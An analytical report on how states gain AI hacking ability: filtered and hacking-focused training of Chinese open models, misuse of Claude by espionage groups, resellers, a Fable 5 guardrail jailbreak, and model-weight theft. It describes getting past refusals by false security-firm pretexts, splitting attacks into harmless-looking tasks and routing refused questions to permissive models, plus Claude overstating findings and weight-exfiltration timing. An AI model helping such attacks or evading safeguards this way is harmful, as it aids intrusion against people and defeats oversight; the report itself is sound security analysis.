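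Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once, supported by changes to the software that generates attempts and checks the practice environments. Moonshot reports that the new model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

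According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot said the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. The company traced the rise to security content in the mid-training data (a more selective collection used between pre-training and fine-tuning) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the version it planned to publish, but kept the general coding tasks.

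It then compared that version with one trained without the removal. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, with the usual protections against exploits switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program, a short hint and three attempts to run code of its choice.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's internal exploit test |
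|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking data removed | 81.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking data kept | 90.5 |

If Moonshot tested all three in the same way, most of the improvement survived the removal:

**(81.0 − 33) / (90.5 − 33) = 48 / 57.5 ≈ 83 percent**

This calculation slightly understates the removal's effect, because scores have less room to rise near 100. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Measured in log-odds, the scale behind CAISI's ability scores, the gain shrank to about 73 percent of its original size.

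This is the best public evidence that general training can raise hacking skill. It also makes it less likely that filtering was the main cause of Kimi K3's weakness. If the model had mainly lacked hacking examples, training that left them out should not have helped so much. Because both models share the same base, the result suggests that weak pre-training did not hold Kimi K3 back on this test.

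The comparison has weaknesses, though. Moonshot filtered only the later training, so the model kept what it had learned about attacks in pre-training. A filter also misses material that nobody recognises as relevant, such as ordinary work on memory errors. Scores on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks rose only from 55.95 to 61.2 percent, while the exploit score more than doubled. The scales differ, but the small gain in coding doesn't obviously explain the large gain in hacking. The extra training may have brought the model past a threshold, or taught it a persistence that matters more in exploit work.

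Maier does not say how many tasks the test had. If each task was scored as solved or unsolved, the smallest test that could produce both 90.5 and 81.0 percent has 21 tasks (19 and 17 solved). With a few dozen tasks, chance could easily explain the difference between the two versions, but the improvement over Kimi K3 is too large for chance to explain.

Colville also reports that Mythos 5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by only three percentage points on a "key cybersecurity benchmark", which he does not name. If he means Moonshot's internal test, Mythos 5 scored about 84 and the unfiltered Kimi would have beaten it. That would explain Moonshot's stated aim not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes. But strong models all score near the top of an easy test, so Kimi K3.1 Pro might be much further behind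 on a harder one, such as ExploitBench. Moonshot itself says its model trails closed models that had been public for at least three months.

Colville says that Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its cyber tests and found that, unlike Alibaba's Qwen, the model never refused on safety grounds. These results confirm that the published model is strong for an open one, but not what the removal achieved, because outsiders do not have the unfiltered version to compare it with.

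Moonshot benefits from its own explanation. The draft export rules would restrict AI tools that help find software flaws, so a company that sells abroad has good reason to show that it limits what its models can do. Crediting its own reinforcement learning also helps Moonshot answer the accusation of copying.

The experiment also did not isolate the effect of distillation. Colville says the Moonshot team attributed the gain in hacking skill to better coding data in general. Anthropic says Moonshot saved some of Claude's answers for training during the summer. If those answers improved the coding data, distillation contributed indirectly to the hacking skill, but nobody outside Moonshot can say by how much.

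A Chinese company has held an unfiltered version of its model that is better at exploits than the one it published. A Chinese agency that could obtain the unfiltered version would not be limited to what foreign testers can download.

### Training directly on hacking exercises

Unlike Moonshot, Z.ai added hacking to its training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company produced GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without new pre-training or architecture changes. It used a larger and more varied set of practice environments, many built by AI agents. Another agent graded the attempts, and its verdict counted only if it had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Some environments rewarded the model for finding security flaws.

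In Z.ai's own tests, the score on ExploitBench more than doubled. The article says Z.ai wanted a model that was better at finding flaws and had not planned such a large gain in exploiting them. It also attributes the gain to rewards for exploiting flaws, so the training probably included some exploit work. If Anthropic's account of the puzzles is right, GLM-5.3 also learned from an American model's solutions. Its improvement therefore can't show what reinforcement learning alone would have achieved, but it shows that a model can become much better at exploiting flaws within about two months with no change to its pre-training. Kimi took about three months, from July to October.

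Smaller experiments give a clearer idea of how few examples a student model needs. They use capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. For *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues collected solutions that human players had published online and had language models turn them into realistic records of a hacker typing commands and a computer responding, without running the exercises. Open models trained on these records improved by up to 13.1 percentage points on three sets of puzzles. The best had 32 billion weights and performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading closed model of 2024.

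*CTF-Dojo* (2025), by the same researchers, built 658 working exercises to check whether recorded solutions worked. Models trained on just 486 verified records gained up to 11.6 points. The best model, again with 32 billion weights, solved 31.9 percent of the test puzzles on the first attempt.

These numbers are far smaller than the millions of exchanges in the distillation campaigns. If a provider's filter blocked 99.9 percent of 500,000 hacking requests, it would still let through 500 answers, about as many as the researchers used. But capture-the-flag puzzles are much easier than attacks on a modern browser, and small models gain more from a few good examples than a model like Kimi K3 would. The *Cyber-Zero* records also came from material people had already published, which no American provider can withhold.

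Chinese companies are building such datasets themselves. The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Security AGI Lab, describes a model made specifically for security work. The lab generated training data for the field and used it in continued pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer with data like this depends less on American models' answers about attacks, although those models could still help it build a stronger general model to start from.

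The same methods could undo Moonshot's removal of offensive hacking material from the training data. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can train it on hacking exercises, and a state security service would have better exercises than the public does. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate the risk. If a state had enough chips to train a model of that size, the protection would last only until it trained the model on the missing examples.

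## Using another developer's model without owning it

A state can benefit from a model without training one. If its hackers can send requests to a leading American model, they can use that model's skill from the day they log in until its developer cuts off their access. They don't get a copy of the model, so when the access ends they keep only the work it has done for them.

| Form of access | What the user needs | What the model's developer can still do |
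|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account under a false identity | A plausible name, location and means of payment | Monitor requests, refuse them, weaken the answers or close the account |
| Reseller | Money for the reseller | The same, but the developer sees the reseller's accounts, not the customer |
| Unauthorised entry to a restricted model | Login details from an approved organisation, or someone inside one | The same, once the developer learns of the entry |
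| Download of an open-weight model | Enough chips to run it | Nothing |

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-described case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

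The hackers connected Claude to ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote almost no malware. They also built a framework that kept track of each attack. After a person entered a target, Claude split the work into small jobs for other instances of Claude, and each job looked harmless on its own. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to attack anyone, the hackers also claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was testing their clients' defences.

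In an example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit, and using it to get in. A person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. Once inside a network, Claude collected passwords and certificates and worked out which systems they opened. In one database theft, it extracted account details, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the data, and sorted it by intelligence value. This took Claude two to six hours and a person five to 20 minutes. Claude also kept notes that let another operator take over, and Anthropic saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams.

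Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It bases this on the number and speed of the requests, which reached several per second, but it doesn't say how it measured "work". By time, the human share in the two examples was much smaller:

**2 minutes / (2 minutes + 1 hour) ≈ 3 percent**

**20 minutes / (20 minutes + 6 hours) ≈ 5 percent**

The rest of the human effort may have gone into choosing targets, running the framework and checking results. Checking mattered because Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

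Critics object that outsiders can't check this account. Anthropic named no victims, published no prompts, and gave other defenders no network addresses or malware samples to search for in their own records. It also didn't explain how it concluded that the group worked for the Chinese state. The National (2026) quotes an X user who similarly complained that the claims in the company's September 2026 threat report "cannot be verified".

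Anthropic has a commercial interest in the case, which it uses to argue that defenders need Claude too. But it had to admit that hackers had used prompts to get its model to attack people. This admission makes it easier to believe that the campaign happened than to trust the 80 to 90 percent figure or the attribution, both of which rest on Anthropic's word.

### State-linked hacking in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more evidence for a Russian case, involving a group called GTG-20006. Anthropic considers the group's activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole the software development kit for a drone's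 vision system.

Spies have long had to rewrite their malware because security companies eventually learn to recognise it. GTG-20006 used Claude to automate this work. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, changed the code if they did, and repeated this until nothing detected it. People stepped in mostly to adjust the instructions.

The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests to servers that offered them malware. Microsoft had described the same method in July, which supports Anthropic's account of the operation but not its account of what Claude contributed. Anthropic also published the names of the malware, which other defenders can look for.

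The link to a state is weaker in the main Chinese case, GTG-10007. Anthropic traced the group to Chinese-speaking operators who were probably in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. One was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations and ran Claude workflows around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group also collected foreign military documents, which fits the interests of a state, but the only organisations it broke into by hand were Chinese. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not say that any agency ordered it. The students may have worked for the state, hoped to sell to it, or been building a portfolio.

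The hackers in the report all used Claude models on general sale (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. It also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The hackers used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, but at a scale that would previously have taken a team. A state can therefore gain a lot from a foreign model that is much worse at writing exploits than the best models.

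### False accounts and transfer stations

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but Chinese businesses, including large technology companies, use it anyway, according to Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*. Some open accounts under false identities. Others go through transfer stations, resellers that forward requests to American models on behalf of customers the developers don't serve.

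A transfer station needs many accounts. According to Anthropic, operators create thousands of them with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. A stolen key lets a hacker run attacks at the victim's expense and makes the requests look like the victim's own. One hacktivist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that some intermediaries automatically hide information about the user, and that Chinese AI companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

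Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba gives an idea of the scale. In a letter dated 10 June 2026, it told Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the Senate Banking Committee, that operators linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, as The Standard reported. They used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Over those 45 days, the average was:

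**28.8 million / (25,000 × 45) ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day**

A busy programmer could make that many requests, so the average account wouldn't have stood out by volume alone. But the accounts probably weren't all active at once. Anthropic later reported a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is much easier to notice.

The letter was about collecting answers for training, which Anthropic warned the senators could help China reach Mythos Preview's abilities sooner. Alibaba denies the accusation, according to Business Standard. The same kind of network of accounts could serve an intelligence agency as easily as a company. Anthropic found that some accounts carrying Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so their operators seem to sell to anyone.

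A secret service would take a risk by buying model access from transfer stations. Some save their customers' exchanges with the model and sell them to AI laboratories. One fraudulent reseller, run by a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap Claude access but gave customers a different model and stole their login details. Anthropic says MiniMax runs a transfer station through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection.

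### What a provider can see, refuse and cut off

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. Anthropic has published an analysis of the methods used by 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber use. A state that uses Claude for an attack may therefore reveal its targets, tools and stolen data to an American company.

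Users who think they are using a Chinese model can unknowingly reveal sensitive information to a US company. DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed customer requests to Claude, where Anthropic could read them. The customers had no way of knowing that their data would end up in the United States. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person in Chengdu, including footage from hundreds of cameras. Another was handling data from a Russian defence agency and exposed working login details for a government database.

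Refusals are less reliable than monitoring. GTG-1002 got around them by telling a false story and splitting its work into small tasks, and a user refused by one model can try another. Anthropic describes a platform that gave life-science researchers, including some with military ties, access to American models from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. When Claude was likely to refuse a biology question, the platform sent the question to a more permissive model. Z.ai's researchers did much the same when Fable's safeguards interfered with their hacking puzzles.

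A provider can also give worse answers to a customer it suspects of misuse, without telling them. The American agencies recommend this against companies that collect outputs for training. It could also hinder a hacker, who would have to work out whether an exploit failed because the target was secure, the model made a mistake, or the provider deliberately made the answer worse. But a provider that misjudges a customer would sabotage legitimate work, including network defense.

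Cutting off the user is the strongest response, but it may not last. Anthropic took ten days to map GTG-1002's operation, banning accounts as it found them. The operator of the biology platform was back within days of being banned in May 2026. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. Osawa reports that Anthropic began asking some customers for government-issued photo ID and a picture of themselves, and that a Beijing founder suddenly lost access to Claude Code the same week. An intelligence service can produce false documents more easily than a start-up can, so the checks probably hinder companies more than spies.

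For a state, the greatest weakness of this route is that it could fail in a crisis. An American provider that accepts that some use will go undetected in peacetime could impose much stricter checks at the start of a conflict, just when the state needed the model most. The state would then have to move any operations built around Claude to another model in a hurry.

### Foreign models as research assistants

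A rival's AI laboratory can also use a foreign model to help build its own. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop infrastructure for training models, build practice environments for reinforcement learning and research model architecture. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had Claude write the software for its distillation work, then start training runs and monitor them. Z.ai used Claude to write training tasks and tests for them, and to decide which training data to keep.

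This overlaps with distillation, since several of these companies were also collecting Claude's answers. But Claude can also help a laboratory build a new model without its answers being used as training data. For example, if Claude fixes a program that wastes a tenth of the laboratory's computing power, the laboratory can use that power for other work. Hiding Claude's reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent this kind of help, because the researcher only needs working code.

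The time saved depends on how much of a project consists of work the model can speed up. If that work takes up a share f of the project and the model makes it s times faster, the share of time saved is:

**f × (1 − 1/s)**

Suppose, again using invented figures, that programming takes up 40 percent of a 12-month project and the model doubles the speed of programming. The project then takes 20 percent less time, finishing about ten weeks early. Even instant programming couldn't save more than 40 percent, because training runs would still take as long as before. The real figures for Chinese laboratories are not public. Anthropic's account shows that they used Claude for this work, but not how much longer the work would have taken with their own models.

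It is hard to block a rival's use of a model without also blocking other customers. A request to fix a training program looks the same from Alibaba as from an American student, so a provider has to identify the customer as well as the subject of the request. The customer also reveals confidential information to the provider. One document that DeepSeek passed to Claude set out the full specifications, organisation and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme.

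### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

To limit misuse, Anthropic chose who could use its strongest cyber models. It gave Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing partners and other selected organisations. In June, it released Mythos 5 to a restricted group and Fable 5 to the public. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with guardrails that prevent its use for cybersecurity. Anyone who could get past those guardrails might obtain some of the restricted model's capabilities through an ordinary account.

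Within days of the release, Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the Trump administration. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the problem minor and refused to fix it.

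On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad (Kahn, 2026). It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

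The department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called this a significant new application of export control powers to AI, which raised questions for other American developers.

The controls lasted 18 days. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) notes that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from 1 July. In September, Anthropic again gave the two models different levels of access, making Fable 5.1 generally available and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic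 releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The order showed that a government can cut off worldwide access to a closed model in an evening. It was poorly suited to keeping out a particular rival, because it also cut off American companies and allied governments. If Anthropic had relied on customers to state their nationality, a Chinese user with a false American identity could have kept access while an honest Canadian lost it.

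### Unauthorised use of a restricted model

At least one group has used Mythos Preview without permission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly since. A source supported this account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The source said the group didn't use the model for cybersecurity work.

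One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, which helped the group get access, according to Fortune (2026). The group didn't need to break into Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and had "no evidence" that the incident had affected its own (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026). Each organisation with legitimate access adds employees, contractors and computers that an intruder could exploit. If a few hobbyists could get access on the first day, a patient, well-funded intelligence service might too.

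There is very little evidence that a rival state has done this. Albergotti reported that the White House had imposed the June controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person, who didn't identify the group or explain how it got in. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House hadn't mentioned Chinese access during their talks about Fable and the controls. Officials may have had intelligence they didn't share, but the suspicion could also be mistaken or a convenient justification for an unpopular order.

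Criminals have also tried to get access to a Claude model before its release. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, including keys to several providers' models. The group then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen ways to get pre-release access and failed each time.

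The public record contains one well-supported case of people using a restricted cyber model without authorisation. They had no known link to a state and no reported interest in hacking. There is no publicly confirmed case of a state using such a model. However, Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects, and the public learned of this intrusion in April from Bloomberg, two weeks after it began.

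### Open weights as the main route for states without leading laboratories

A state that downloads an open-weight model avoids most of these problems, since no provider can watch it or close its account, and its engineers can train away any refusals. It can keep using the model during a war, and neither the publisher nor a foreign government can later take the copy back. The Commerce Department could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers Anthropic controlled, but a similar order against Kimi K3 would leave every existing copy working. In June, Axios described the capabilities that worried the Five Eyes as "downloadable and impossible to recall".

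Downloading an open model is probably the most dependable way for Russia, Iran and North Korea to get a capable hacking model. The best open models trail the closed ones by four to seven months in most hacking tests. Once a developer publishes an open model, these states can get it almost immediately and only have to install it.

They do need chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Business Standard. If each weight takes up half a byte, a common degree of compression, the memory needed just to hold the model is:

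**2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes**

That would fill the memory of 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would need three typical servers. Any of these states could probably obtain that many chips, even under sanctions. Running hundreds of copies against many targets at once would take far more chips, so smaller open models may be more practical for that.

The state gets these benefits only if it runs the model itself. The user with the Russian defence agency's data chose DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, but used the company's online service and so had no control over where the requests went. Running the same weights on a Russian server would have kept the data in Russia.

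Private use of open models is also hard to measure. Anthropic's threat reports draw on records of people using Claude, but investigators have no such records for a model running in a military data centre. They have to infer its use from what they find on victims' computers or on servers that hackers leave exposed, so published cases probably understate the importance of open models compared with closed ones.

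American companies disagree about whether governments should restrict open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed an open letter that opposed broad limits and called instead for targeted legal action against unlawful copying. Three days later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on all open-weight models but wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also questioned whether openness helps defenders more than attackers.

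American rules could stop American companies from publishing open models that are good at hacking, but the strongest of these models are now Chinese. China's proposed export ban could therefore do more than any US government action to keep other states from getting them. The ban would affect only future releases, so states that had already downloaded GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 could keep improving their copies.

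## Stealing model weights and research

A state has to steal a closed model's weights to control it as fully as a model it can download. As soon as the weights are copied, the state has the whole model, including abilities that the developer doesn't sell to the public. A state that stole Mythos Preview, for example, would get all of its skill at writing exploits, which distillers have had little chance to copy. It could also use the model without Anthropic's filters or monitoring.

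The stolen copy would also be more useful for distillation than the same model behind an API, because its holder could read every reasoning trace and the probability of every possible next token, which providers usually hide.

Besides the weights, the thief needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure of the network that the weights fit into, according to a study of how to protect weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

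Some hackers may run a stolen model on other people's hardware. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that a suspected Chinese group ran AI models in cloud systems it had broken into. Hackers also need software that connects the model to their tools, but they can build this before they steal the model.

A stolen copy doesn't receive the developer's later improvements, and Mythos Preview had a successor within months. To keep up, a thief would have to break in again, perhaps after the developer had noticed the first theft and tightened its security. A state with good laboratories could instead train the stolen model further.

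### How long it takes to copy a model

Developers of closed models rarely publish their size, so Kimi K3 has to serve as a stand-in. Its compressed weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, or 11.2 trillion bits. The copying time depends on the speed of the connection:

**At 1 gigabit per second: 11.2 trillion / 1 billion = 11,200 seconds ≈ 3 hours**

**At 10 megabits per second: 11.2 trillion / 10 million = 1.12 million seconds ≈ 13 days**

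With a fast connection, a thief could finish copying the weights overnight. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding them, its staff have almost two weeks to notice. Such a limit needn't disturb customers much, because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, a machine writing 1,000 tokens a second would need 11 years to send as much data as the weights contain, so a sudden transfer of gigabytes is easy to spot.

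The limit has to apply to all the machines together. A thief who could copy different parts of the file through 50 machines, each limited to 10 megabits per second, would finish in about six hours. Somebody also has to watch the traffic. Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* describes a group that stole data from research institutions for more than a year before anyone detected it. To make the copying last a year, the developer would need a limit of:

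**11.2 trillion bits / 31.5 million seconds ≈ 0.36 megabits per second**

That is enough for about 11,000 tokens of text a second, which might suit a single server but not all of a large developer's customers.

Traffic limits also can't stop an employee who leaves with the weights on a portable drive. RAND therefore favours interfaces that let staff work with a model without being able to copy all its weights. It argues that most jobs at an AI company don't require the ability to copy them.

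### RAND's security levels

The scale that people in the field use to discuss this kind of security comes from RAND's study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff at leading AI companies. They identified 38 ways to attack weights and defined five security levels, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND study.

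Each level corresponds to a stronger class of attacker, from opportunistic criminals at level 1 to the best-resourced state operations at level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for AI data centres, describes level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Even level 5 doesn't guarantee that a state's attack will fail.

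RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale from weights to research. It suggests that most frontier developers might already follow the practices the lower levels require. A developer could probably reach Level 3, which protects against organised criminals and disloyal employees, and still operate like a normal company. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to protect against highly capable states, and could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and travel restrictions. Some of these measures may need government help and years of preparation.

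CNAS says that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, but that doesn't mean they can keep out a determined intelligence service. If the strongest protections take years to build, a state has a better chance of stealing weights now than later.

### Stealing methods instead of a model

A spy can also steal the methods that developers use to build models, such as a better way to select training data or run reinforcement learning. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others can be described in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

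Limits on outgoing traffic can't stop a leak like that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated attacks that exploit people and careless procedures as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. The main defence is to divide up the research so that few employees know all of it. But researchers who can't discuss their work freely will probably make slower progress, so a developer with very strict secrecy could lose part of the lead it was trying to protect.

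Methods are valuable because they reduce the computing power that a developer needs. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power required for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a follower is m months behind in methods and steals everything it lacks, the share of its previous computing power that it still needs is:

**2^(−m/8)**

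For a six-month gap, this is about 59 percent, so the follower could train an equally good model with roughly 40 percent less computing power. That would help make up for China's shortage of chips. But the historical average includes methods that researchers published openly, so a thief might gain much less from the secret ones.

### The Linwei Ding case

In the best-documented insider case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. He began uploading the files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* This information could help a company train many generations of models, but it did not include a finished model.

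While still at Google, Ding visited Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that had offered to make him its chief technology officer, and later founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his badge so that he would appear to be at the office when he was in China.

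A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme, but only in late 2023, after the period of theft the judge considered.

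On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The case proves that an employee can take valuable research out of a leading AI company, but not that the Chinese state sent Ding or received the files.

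### Hacking campaigns against AI research

The evidence of state involvement is stronger for hacking. UNC6508, a Chinese state group, specifically targeted unpublished AI research at North American academic, medical and military institutions, according to Google's September research, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. This is the group that went undetected for more than a year. Reuters says the group also looked for information on drones, military strategy and cyber warfare programmes.

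Google also found that criminals had stolen AI models, source code and research from companies in technology, health care, pharmaceuticals and media, then threatened to publish them unless the companies paid. Google didn't name the victims, and a hospital supplier's private model, for example, would be very different from a frontier model such as Mythos Preview. In February, Google said it had not seen advanced hacking groups of the kind states use directly attack frontier models or generative AI products. The September findings don't contradict this, because a research institution may have valuable AI work without having a frontier model.

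Another Chinese-aligned group, TA419, targeted people who study AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes several of its campaigns in July. The hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. They asked experts to join a fake advisory committee or contribute to a Senate report. In February, they had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude.

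Anyone who replied got a link to a fake Microsoft login page. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the page passed the password and one-time code to Microsoft's real servers, then captured the file that keeps a user logged in. An ordinary code sent to the victim's phone therefore gave no protection.

Proofpoint thinks the hackers wanted to understand American AI policy. Such knowledge could help China anticipate export controls, but it wouldn't give a laboratory any weights or training methods. A campaign two years earlier is more relevant to theft from developers. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* says Proofpoint found a China-linked group, UNK_SweetSpecter, targeting people at AI companies, including OpenAI employees. An employee's account might contain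 research discussions or provide a first step towards the systems that hold the weights.

### Whether weights or methods save more time

For a single capability, stolen weights save more time, because the thief doesn't have to train anything. But a state with good laboratories was going to build a similar model fairly soon anyway. The most it can save is:

**time saved = lag − time the theft takes**

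On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 lagged Mythos Preview by a little over four months. If China had stolen Mythos Preview three months after the announcement, it would have gained little more than a month there. If the lag had been seven months, it would have gained four months. The gain would be larger for skills on which Chinese models are further behind, or if the theft took place before the announcement. Distillation may already have shortened the lag, in which case theft would save less time than it would for a laboratory working alone.

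The laboratory still has to train a model with the stolen methods before they provide a capability, but it can reuse them for later models. As a hypothetical example, if the methods shortened the development of each of the next six models by a month, they would save six months in total. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more strategically valuable than any single model. They add that the methods are worth much less to a thief without enough computing power, data and engineers.

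A Chinese intelligence service that urgently needed one hacking capability would gain more from stealing weights than methods. A Chinese laboratory trying to stay near the frontier for years would probably gain more from methods, although weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them. China's best laboratories have the engineers to use stolen methods, but those engineers might soon discover the same methods themselves. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no such laboratories, so they have less use for methods.

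### The lack of a confirmed weight theft

None of the incidents that Google, Proofpoint and American prosecutors have described is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The nearest precedents are leaks. RAND says that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. It cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in 2024. Neither leak shows that a state can break into today's leading laboratories.

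The lack of a confirmed case offers little reassurance, because a theft might never become public. Copying leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A developer that does notice has commercial reasons to stay quiet, and an intelligence agency might ask it to. Even in Ding's case, prosecutors didn't bring charges until March 2024, 22 months after his first upload.

If p is the probability that a theft would have become public by now, hearing nothing changes the odds that one has happened as follows:

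**new odds = old odds × (1 − p)**

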